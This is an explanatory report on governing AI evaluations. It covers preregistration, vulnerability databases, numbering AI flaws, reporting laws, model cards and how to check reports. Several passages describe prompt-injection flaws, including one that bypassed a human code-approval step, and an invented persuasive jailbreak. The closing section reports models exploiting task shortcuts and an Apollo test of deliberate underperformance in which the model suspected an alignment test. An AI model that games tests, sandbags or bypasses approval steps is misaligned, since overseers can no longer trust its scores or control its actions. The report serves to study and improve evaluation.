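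### Preregistering an AI evaluation

Preregistration means recording a plan, with a trusted date, before running the test. Carro and colleagues set out a six-phase procedure for this. Evaluators define their goals, choose the test and the method of analysis, and write a project plan. They then submit these to a repository that date-stamps them, before collecting any data. They may depart from the plan but must explain each change in the final report. The plan can stay private, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities, but the public then cannot tell when a result has gone unreported.

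The procedure has had little practical testing. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so none of the six is a real evaluation that followed the procedure from the start. They leave building and running the registry to others. Reuel and colleagues found no preregistration link for any of the 635 benchmarks in their audit. The audit only covers what the records mention, so it doesn't show that nobody preregisters, and a few projects had preregistered AI studies by late 2026.

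*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) shows why an outside registry matters. It includes plans for 17 stages of a study, with file times from the researchers' own computer. The researchers acknowledge that these times record when they wrote the plans but don't prove it, because depositing the files later cannot establish when they were written.

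*norregel* (2026), a benchmark about figures in Norwegian law, published its plan on Zenodo, a public research archive, which gave the plan an independent date. This was about 13 minutes before the first logged attempt to run the test. Preparing the plan improved the test, because an audit of an earlier draft found a wrong answer in the answer key, as well as answer formats that the scoring software could not read. But *norregel* published its list of models only after the runs were finished, and disclosed this as a deviation. Without a public list in advance, readers have to trust that no model was dropped after a disappointing score.

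Even if an independent party records the registration date, the tester may already have run the test. A drug company cannot easily complete a trial in secret and then register it as new, because trials need patients, doctors and months or years of treatment. By contrast, an AI developer can run a benchmark overnight and register the test after seeing the score.

Outside researchers can avoid this problem by registering a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns researchers who try different models and settings until they get the result they want. The study tested 14 existing models, then registered its datasets, 11 configurations and rules for choosing future models on 25 March 2026. It then applied the plan to six models released after that date. This works less well for developers unless they register before training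 a model, because they can test it long before its release.

Secrecy is easier to handle. PRML, the tool in the Manifund appeal, calculates a hash of the plan and has an independent service date it. The AI developer can reveal the plan later, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. But a company could have ten secret plans dated and reveal only the one that went well. To prevent this, a registry would have to list every entry publicly, even if only as a hash, and set a deadline for each result. PRML's developer does not claim that it proves a result correct, and says adoption of such tools is close to zero.

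### What counts as one test

The strongest practical objection is that AI developers test their models continually. During training, they may run the same benchmark on hundreds of intermediate versions, mostly to find faults or decide what to try next. If each run needed its own entry, the registry would fill with results that few people would want to read, and developers would have a reason to test less.

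Drug regulation exempts most early research from the legal duty to register. AI developers could likewise register only the tests they intend to cite publicly or use in deciding whether to release a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a similar approach for tests for harmful behaviour. Before a deployment decision, evaluators would register the kinds of harm they will look for, how they will sample cases and which results would change the decision.

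Carro and colleagues suggest naming in advance which tests will be used to track progress during development and which to judge the finished model. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, applied this idea. The researchers treated all their earlier test cases as diagnostic. They fixed the final dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping point, limited how many changes they could make, and kept every failed attempt. If they used the final dataset to tune a later version, they could no longer present it as an independent test.

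Large developers would need a lighter procedure for routine tests. Carro and colleagues consider their own procedure unsuitable for very short timelines and for established tests with standard methods, and much pre-release testing is of these kinds. A developer could instead file one standing entry listing the benchmarks, settings and pass marks it will use for every major model. It would then have to report a result on each benchmark for the exact version it releases, however many earlier versions it had tested.

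A standing entry would reveal a missing benchmark, but it would not stop a developer from tuning its models to the listed questions. To prevent that, an outside group would have to keep the final questions private and run them once on the release version. The group could also refuse to test any model whose developer had not registered, much as medical journals refuse unregistered trials. That would work only if developers wanted the group's score as much as researchers want to publish in a leading journal.

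## Software vulnerability databases as a precedent for shared identifiers

Clinical trial registries give every study a number so that readers can find its record. Software companies and security researchers have used shared numbers for individual flaws since 1999, and several groups now want the same for failures of AI models. By late 2026 the system for software flaws had been through a long backlog and a funding crisis, and AI was flooding it with new reports.

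### Names, numbers and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that software makers, journalists and security tools can all identify it in the same way. According to NIST, the non-profit MITRE maintains the programme, and the US government sponsors it through the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. MITRE shares the work of assigning numbers with authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them companies that number flaws in their own products. By August 2026, the programme had more than 530 of these authorities, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

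NIST separately runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), the NVD's software copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected product versions. NIST calls this work enrichment. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. Companies use programs called scanners to check their computers for known flaws. According to *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), scanners typically use the CVE number to identify a flaw and the score to rank its urgency.

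### One flaw from report to repair

GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the text of a private discussion. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2024-3303, and its entry at CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, shows the main steps towards a repair.

1. Someone reported the flaw through HackerOne, a website that passes such reports to companies.
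2. GitLab, which is a numbering authority, reserved a number. The number contains the year 2024, but the record became public only on 13 February 2025.
3. The public record listed three ranges of affected versions and the first safe version after each: 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.
4. CISA added its own assessment. It knew of no attacks that used the flaw and thought an attack would be hard to automate, but rated the technical impact as total.

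A company running GitLab 17.7.2 could then have learned of the flaw without reading any of this. Its scanner would have found that 17.7.2 was in an affected range and reported CVE-2024-3303. Once an administrator installed 17.7.4, the warning would have disappeared.

The shared number linked the records at GitLab, HackerOne, CISA and CIRCL, so they did not need to agree on a description of the flaw. AI benchmarks have no such number, so Reuel and colleagues had to match them by name, which led to many errors. The GitLab record also links to the original report and GitLab's own discussion, but readers need permission to open them. The public can therefore learn which versions are dangerous without getting instructions for an attack.

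### The backlog that NIST gave up on

The NVD has been behind since early 2024. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

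On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every flaw in its vulnerability database. The database still lists them all, but analysts now start with those most likely to cause widespread harm. NIST moved the backlog from before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can request details of a particular flaw by email.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but the numbering authority is often the company that made the faulty product. For those flaws, readers may now have only the company's own rating, just as they often have only one organisation's score for an AI model.

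The CVE numbers remained usable throughout the backlog. The backlog did the least damage where people who knew the product had supplied the details. A scanner that relied on NIST's product lists could miss a flaw that nobody had enriched, but GitLab had put the affected versions in its own record, where any program could find them.

### The funding scare of April 2025

MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme, which issues the identifiers, was due to expire on 16 April 2025, and shortly beforehand MITRE warned that it might not be renewed. In KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay up but nobody would add new flaws after that date. CISA then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

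Several other bodies now offer alternatives or additions to the programme, and they protect against different things.

- Members of the CVE programme's board backed a new CVE Foundation because they worried about relying on a single funder, as described in Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains*.
- The EU Vulnerability Database gives Europe its own service, but it is built around CVE numbers and so still depends on someone issuing them.
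- GCVE, a European initiative, has its own numbering system and lists the GitLab flaw as GCVE-0-2024-3303. The 0 stands for the CVE programme, and other issuers have their own codes, so they can assign numbers without asking a central office.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a more thorough reform that would separate the catalogue of numbers from services such as severity scoring. Several governments, charities and companies would pay for a global catalogue, and each country or region could build its own services on top of it. The think tank notes that the US government has been the only funder since 1999 and that the programme's annual budget is not public.

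CISA opposes privatisation, arguing that companies would have conflicts of interest. That objection is fair for a catalogue run by software makers but weaker for one funded by several governments. In its September 2025 roadmap, CISA said it was evaluating ways to diversify the funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*.

The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. Its board learned in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted in a CSO story reposted by longform.social (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) still described CISA as the sole sponsor that April. By July, US policy experts were discussing a proposal to write the programme into the annual defence policy bill, according to the Institute for Security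 and Technology's *Vulns + AI = Oh My!* (2026). A law could make it harder for an agency to drop the programme, but it would not by itself add a second funder.

### A flood of flaws found by AI

Numbering authorities had published more than 67,000 flaws in 2026 by 18 September, and a forecasting site expected 96,000 by the end of December, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026). The total passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). At their record 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could enrich about 42% of that number in a year.

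*CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) attributes much of the increase to AI-assisted research. GitHub, which hosts software projects and is a numbering authority, had published more than 7,000 numbers by August. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli told a security conference that inaccurate AI-written reports had flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year. Most later reports were valid, which made the false ones harder to spot. Some maintainers found it quicker to change their code than to check whether a convincing report was true.

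False reports also reached the official database. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog checked 55 flaws with CVE numbers from a single GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. Evidently, a flaw can receive a CVE number without anyone having reproduced it.

Withdrawing a false record doesn't always remove its effects. *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs*, from the makers of the AI chat interface Open WebUI, describes a security website that correctly labelled one record as rejected, but showed an AI-written summary on the same page explaining how attackers could exploit the flaw. The withdrawal notice appeared only in the description. The structured fields still described a live flaw, and the summary reflected those fields. Every Eval Ever also keeps retracted records, so it should store the retraction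 in a field that every program has to read, not only in a written note.

The CVE programme has responded partly by asking more of the people who submit flaws. Under its six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, OpenAI and Anthropic can number flaws that their models find in certain software. They must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and give the most usable information they can about affected versions. If the software's maker is not a numbering authority, the companies must give it 72 hours to get a number from an organisation of its choice before they publish their own.

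People who run the programme disagree about whether it can cope. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in August that it "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on the programme's board, said she did not think it could keep up. In its September framework for improving quality, CISA suggests measuring how many records meet agreed criteria and how often records need correction, but Mascellino notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines.

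A registry of AI evaluations could easily develop the same bottlenecks. A core maintainer now reviews each submission to Every Eval Ever, which will become impractical if agents run and submit evaluations in large numbers. The registry could handle more submissions if evaluators exported complete records from their logs and people reviewed only disputed or especially important results. It would also need more than one funder, or at least complete copies elsewhere and a numbering system that could continue without the registry's main host.

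### Which AI failures can get a CVE number

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition covers stolen data, altered files and crashed servers. It doesn't obviously cover a model that gives biased hiring advice, because the model can do so without being attacked.

The programme has mostly kept to this definition for AI. In October 2025 its AI working group presented a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, and emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). NVIDIA argues for a similar boundary, with CVE numbers for flaws in the software around a model. It would handle tampered model files through supply-chain security, and treat bias, memorised data and susceptibility to attack as statistical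 behaviour that application designers must manage. NVIDIA releases models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of a public list of defects, but its position fits the programme's definition.

OpenAI (2025) takes the same position in its policy as a numbering authority. It excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and ways of getting around its usage rules from CVE numbering, and directs reports of them to other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. A person who finds a serious jailbreak in ChatGPT can therefore report it, but can't expect a CVE number that other researchers can cite.

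### Proposals for a separate list

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Sven Cattell and colleagues, proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat built on this later in 2024. They called such behaviour a safety hazard to distinguish it from a security vulnerability, and suggested the following procedure.

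1. A user checks the model card to see whether the behaviour is outside the model's stated intent and scope, then reports it to the developer.
2. If the developer agrees that it is a hazard, a neutral central committee gives it a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number.
3. If the developer refuses, the user can appeal to a panel.
4. If the panel accepts the hazard, it goes into a public database and the developer issues a warning that links to the entry.

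The panel would have to settle statistical disputes that software maintainers rarely face. If a user submitted ten biased answers from a model, the developer could reply that they were the worst ten of thousands, and the panel could then ask for a fairer sample. If the developer considered its data too sensitive to show the user, the panel would have to judge both sides' claims using data it saw in private.

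A greater weakness is that developers write the scope. One sample statement reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A developer could exclude every failure it did not want to fix, and reports about those failures would probably be closed as invalid. Customers could at least read the exclusions before choosing the model. The proposal would be stronger if the panel could overrule a scope statement that contradicted the developer's advertising for the model.

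The group also outlined a format called HEX (Hazards Exposure eXchange), adapted from one that software suppliers use to declare whether a known vulnerability affects their product. A HEX record would mark each product as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, and give a reason. If a base model had a hazard, a company whose chatbot filtered out the dangerous answers could declare the chatbot unaffected and give "guardrails_in_place" as the reason. Such records would be useful when hundreds of products use one model, although customers would have to trust that the company had tested its filter. The 2024 paper left the full list of fields for later research.

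Nobody had set up the central committee by 2025, when Red Hat's paper on system cards proposed that developers assign their own AI Safety Hazard (ASH) numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could lead to confusion and overlapping numbers, but consider it better than having none. Clashes seem almost certain, because a number such as ASH-2025-0142 contains only the year and a running count, so two developers that each numbered at least 142 hazards in 2025 would both use it. An issuer code like GCVE's would easily prevent this, but someone would still have to compare the entries to find out whether two developers had numbered the same jailbreak separately.

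### A server bug and a persuasive prompt

vLLM is a widely used program for running AI models. According to Last Week in AI (2026), a flaw disclosed on 2 February 2026 as CVE-2026-22778 let attackers take over a vLLM server without logging in, and had a severity score of 9.8. Compare it with an invented prompt that persuades model X to explain how to make a poison by claiming to come from a worried nurse.

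| | Bug in vLLM | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone delimit it? | yes, as a fault in certain versions of a program | only roughly, because other stories and wordings may work too |
| Can someone reproduce it? | usually, with the same input and set-up | yes, but only on some attempts |
| Can the developer fix it? | yes, by changing the code | training or a filter can make it work less often |
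| Can the developer mark it as fixed? | yes, with the number of the repaired version | only with a measured success rate for a dated version |

Suppose the nurse prompt works on 30% of independent attempts. A developer who tries it once will probably see a refusal and might dismiss the report. A developer who tries it nine times has a 96% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96). A useful report would therefore include the number of attempts and successes, the model version, the temperature and the safeguards.

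Showing that the problem is gone takes much more work. If the developer retrains the model and the prompt then fails 20 times in a row, the true success rate could still be about 14%, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, an attacker with a script could try thousands of times, and a different prompt, such as a story about a worried vet, might succeed more often. The developer would also have to repeat the test after each retraining.

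Most jailbreaks should therefore not be recorded as "fixed". A record could instead give the success rate before and after the change, the wordings tested and the date. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a common severity scale because developers will never eliminate jailbreaks completely. Such a scale could help a company decide which jailbreaks to address first, but a single number would hide the difference between a prompt that works half the time and one that works rarely but reveals something far more dangerous.

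A flaw that involves a prompt can belong in either column. GitLab's flaw involved prompt injection, yet its record lists the exact versions affected. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for AI agents, CVE-2026-78379 meant that a crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code before it runs. The GCVE entry advises users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. Both records describe a fault in the software around the model, where programmers could block the attack even if the model still followed malicious prompts.

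Shared identifiers also matter less when only one company can fix a problem. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT on its own servers, users have nothing to install. Red Hat's proposals best suit downloadable models, because thousands of companies may have copies of the same model, and an identifier would let each of them check whether its copy had a known hazard and whether anyone had released a better version.

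### Flaws and scores

An evaluation score needs a different kind of record from a software vulnerability. Model X's score of 71% on benchmark Y describes how often it answered correctly. Its 57 wrong answers are not 57 defects, and the model might answer many of those questions correctly on another attempt. If a later version scores 80%, that does not fix the old result, which still describes the earlier version.

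The records can still refer to each other. A hazard entry for the nurse prompt could link to the tests from before and after retraining, and an evaluation report could list the hazard numbers its authors had checked. Sidhpurwala and colleagues' proposed card already includes the probability that a hazard will occur for a given input, which is in effect a small evaluation result.

Flaw numbers would work especially well for faults in the tests themselves. A broken task in SWE-bench Verified has a clear location, anyone can inspect it, and the benchmark's maintainers can repair it in a new version. The same is true of faults in harnesses. Suppose version 1.4.0 of the harness used on model X cuts off long answers and version 1.4.1 does not. The harness's maintainers could publish a numbered flaw with the affected version, and software could search a registry for every score produced with 1.4.0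 and add a warning. The search would find model X's record, which includes the harness version, but would miss every record that lists the version as "unknown".

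## Who has to report, and what holds developers back

A registry can flag scores from a faulty harness only if someone has submitted them. The leading AI developers have the fullest records of their own tests but have sent very few of them to public collections. Volunteers can copy published tables, but they can't supply settings that a developer never released. Laws in Europe and the United States now require large developers to report some evaluation results, but the companies decide most of the detail, and some reports are confidential.

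### What the laws require

| Rule | Who reports | What about evaluations | To whom | When it must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | developers of general-purpose models | results, with detailed methods and metrics if the model poses systemic risk | EU and national authorities, on request | whenever it goes out of date |
| EU code of practice (2025) | signatories whose models pose systemic risk | results, methods and sample outputs | the EU's AI Office | before certain changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models |
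| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | the public | with each new or substantially modified model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | much the same companies | much the same | the public | much the same |
| US voluntary framework (2026) | developers that choose to take part | access to the model before release | the federal government | not public |

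The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office (part of the European Commission) or a national authority on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets in the file, and the Act gives the public no right to read it. Developers of free, open-source models don't need such a file unless the model poses systemic risk.

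The code of practice is one way to meet these duties. Signatories send the AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three system cards they graded, so officials may now see material that the public does not. If a signatory plans a change that would undermine its case that the model's risks are acceptable, it must revise the report before releasing the change. The six-monthly update has exceptions, for instance when the model has not changed. Signatories publish a summary only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

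SB 53 gives the public more information, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but the law has no numerical test for the term, so it is unclear whether an update like OpenAI's change to GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 qualifies. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports sent to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

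New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow the California law closely, but developers there will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The federal framework is harder to assess. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is in practice a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what results the government receives or in what form.

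None of the four published sets of rules requires a machine-readable format for evaluation results. The EU code's standard form mainly covers the model and its training. In California, an ordinary system card can serve as the report, and a test summary could satisfy the law without giving the harness, temperature or number of questions. The American laws concern catastrophic risks, so they don't cover most of the coding and knowledge benchmarks that customers compare.

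California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million.

### Model cards for health-record software

The US tried a much more specific duty for health-record software. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, published a rule on predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. Developers who supplied such tools with certified software had to disclose 31 items, the same list that Duke's second Model Facts label was designed to cover. The items included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would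 monitor it. Developers also had to review this information regularly and keep it up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals used it. The duty therefore covered almost the whole hospital market, but only for tools that came with the certified software.

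In December 2025, after political priorities had changed, ONC proposed to drop the requirement. When it adopted the rule, it had cited two executive orders, one on racial equity and one on the risks of AI, and ONC (2025) noted that a new order had since revoked both. According to Healthcare Dive, officials also told an advisory committee that the cards put a significant burden on developers without definitive evidence of the expected benefits. ONC's Michael Lipinski added that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to meet the requirement.

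Doctors and hospitals objected to removing the requirements. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, called them "the only enforceable transparency baseline for AI" built into doctors' daily work. The American Hospital Association warned that its members would know less about how developers had designed and tested their tools. A representative of medical practices warned that removing so many certification criteria could shift compliance responsibilities to the practices. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on this point opposed removal.

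ONC's final decision, published in October 2026, removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had planned to remove. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements that hospitals had also defended, but it abolished the model cards and the duty to manage the tools' risks. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the model cards.

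ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. This total covers every criterion that ONC removed or revised, so the model cards alone must cost less. The estimate for the original proposal was almost the same, at $1.53 billion, so either the 20 criteria that ONC spared cost little or the office changed how it calculated the savings.

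The strongest argument for removal was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Some commenters replied that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use a card to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises. This use is plausible, but neither side seems to have measured how often it happened. A count of the hospitals that had rejected or restricted a tool because of its card would have been much better evidence than the number of clinicians who opened one.

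Legislators who want to mandate AI evaluation reports could learn from this by stating who the reports are for, collecting evidence from those readers from the start and applying the duty equally to competing products. The health rule also left the cards inside each developer's software, where only its users could see them. Researchers could not easily collect and compare them, so comparison, one of the main benefits of a common list, was never properly tested.

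### Trade secrets and redaction

Developers have reasons to withhold information even when a law or standard calls for it. Mamirov and colleagues point out that detailed documentation can expose a company's training methods, data sources and model architecture to competitors.

This objection is much weaker for most evaluation metadata. A competitor learns little from a test's temperature setting or number of questions. The harness is a harder case, because a developer may have spent months on a private one that raises its scores by many points. The developer could keep the code secret but report the harness's version and tools, and add a second score from a public harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly allows outside evaluators to use other harnesses but asks them to run at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models through Codex, whose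 command-line version is open-source. Readers then have at least one result they can try to reproduce.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Machine-readable records could follow a similar rule. They would need a value such as "withheld", because an empty field or "unknown" could mean that nobody recorded the setting.

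Readers of a redacted report still can't tell whether the missing parts would have changed their minds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR can therefore rely on the conclusions without seeing the redacted information.

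### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Some test results could help an attacker. If developers reasonably believe that publishing such details would be against the public interest, McCaslin and colleagues let them give the details to an independent body instead, even if STREAM doesn't list those items as sensitive. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can predict every dangerous detail, but developers could also use it to hide embarrassing results. The independent body should therefore state whether it agrees that secrecy was necessary.

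Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may train on the questions or look up the answers. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. This conflicts with publishing item-level files, which are the best evidence of whether a test was good.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict by publishing a few real questions as examples and never using them again. If a benchmark has 200 questions and its owners publish and retire ten, the standard error of later scores rises by less than 3%, since √(200/190) is about 1.026. The owners can publish the remaining questions when they replace the benchmark, and until then a trusted body can inspect them.

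Developers can still publish the model version, the settings and the score. A score can itself be sensitive if criminals could use it to find the best model for a dangerous task, but developers already publish many such scores in their system cards.

### The legal risk of admitting a flaw

A claimant could cite a system card's list of failures against the developer. In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives the developer some protection, because claimants cannot use a repair or warning made after an injury to prove that a product was defective or had needed a warning. A developer can therefore add a failure to its system card after an injury without automatically helping the injured person's case. The rule does not protect failures listed before the injury, when a warning could have helped.

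Disclosing a failure can also help a developer in court, where a company that clearly warned its customers is in a better position than one that knew and said nothing. Lawyers will find this less reassuring if the developer never fixed the failure, or if few customers would have seen the warning.

Legislators could give developers more protection from lawsuits. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on causes. A similar rule for AI reports would make frank disclosure safer for developers, but it would also deprive injured people of useful evidence. As a compromise, the rule could cover only reports that developers file promptly with a regulator, and claimants could still prove the same facts from other documents.

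SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An honest error in a test should therefore be safe to report. But a cautious lawyer may advise a company to say as little as possible, since a short, vague statement is less likely to be false. A prohibition on false statements therefore works better with a list of items that every developer has to report.

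### Who does the work

Good documentation takes staff time, and the information is spread around the company. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers who concentrate on performance, safety teams who assess risks and communications staff who decide what to publish, each with their own internal documents. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which often put several internal teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. This makes both errors and omissions more likely.

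If a developer runs 100 tests on a new model and fills in 30 fields for each, at two minutes per field, the reporting would take 100 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a large company, but it falls in the weeks before release, when the same people are still running tests. Software could fill in most of the fields from the test harness's logs. Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields, with a machine-readable file published alongside the usual PDF or web page.

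Automation helps less with interpretation, because someone still has to decide what a test was meant to show, whether the model cheated and how the result affects the decision to release. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for such problems every time they run an assessment. A developer short of time could publish the scores and settings at release and the fuller analysis by a fixed later date, except for tests that the release decision depends on.

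Small developers and academics have fewer staff than large developers, and a student's paper that omits the temperature setting rarely endangers anyone. The AI Act and SB 53 put their heaviest duties on the largest models. A voluntary registry could similarly accept a short record from everyone and ask for a full one only when the result concerns a widely used model or a serious risk.

### Silent competitors

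A developer that reports a serious failure may look worse than a competitor that never tested for it, because customers and journalists can quote the admission. This gives every company a reason to wait for the others to disclose first.

A law that covers all large developers mostly removes this problem, but it has to define who or what it covers. ONC's requirement applied only to certified software, so a hospital could buy an uncertified tool that came with no card. Thresholds based on revenue or computing power also leave gaps. A company with revenue of $450 million could release a highly capable model in California without publishing the risk assessments that SB 53 requires of larger companies.

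Buyers can set their own conditions. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 federal items into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms. If every buyer writes its own list, developers will face many slightly different demands, and the reports will again be hard to compare. Buyers would do better to agree on one form, such as the Coalition for Health AI's voluntary card. Governments are especially well placed to start, because they buy a lot of software and can publish what they receive.

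Public scoring is another way to put pressure on developers. The best-known example is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its May 2024 edition relied on information from the developers themselves, which gave Stanford details that are hard to find elsewhere but allowed companies to decline to take part. Mamirov and colleagues use only what their software can find online, so they can also score companies that don't cooperate.

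A badly designed score, however, can create the wrong incentives. The scheme by Mamirov and colleagues gives each model up to four points for documenting deceptive behaviour, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. Those models include vision systems, though, and a test for deception may make little sense for a program that only labels images. A developer could still gain points by adding a paragraph about deception, without making the document any more useful. Scorers should let developers mark an item as not applicable and explain why, as STREAM does for some of its criteria.

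Developers also earn points for disclosing results, whether or not the results are good. This partly protects honest developers, since one that fully discloses a failure can score higher than one that discloses nothing.

### Checking whether a report is true

A report can have every field filled in and still be false. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. AI developers, too, mostly test their own products and decide what to publish.

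An honest report can still be wrong. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to OpenAI's guidance, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the tasks as intended. When METR stopped counting these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A record of the first estimate could have listed the correct model, harness, settings and number of tasks and still given a time horizon about twice the corrected one.

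OpenAI lists five common faults that can distort a score.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How evaluators can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits a shortcut | too high | read the logs of successful attempts |
| The model has seen the answers or can find them | too high | check whether it can reproduce details of a task before solving it |
| The model refuses the task | too low | count the refusals |
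| The task is broken | usually too low | check the answer key, files and scoring rule |
| The model underperforms on purpose | too low | read its reasoning, and compare tests with and without a motive to fail |

The last fault is the hardest to rule out. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The good result is therefore weaker evidence about how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test, and readers could not have learned this from the score alone.

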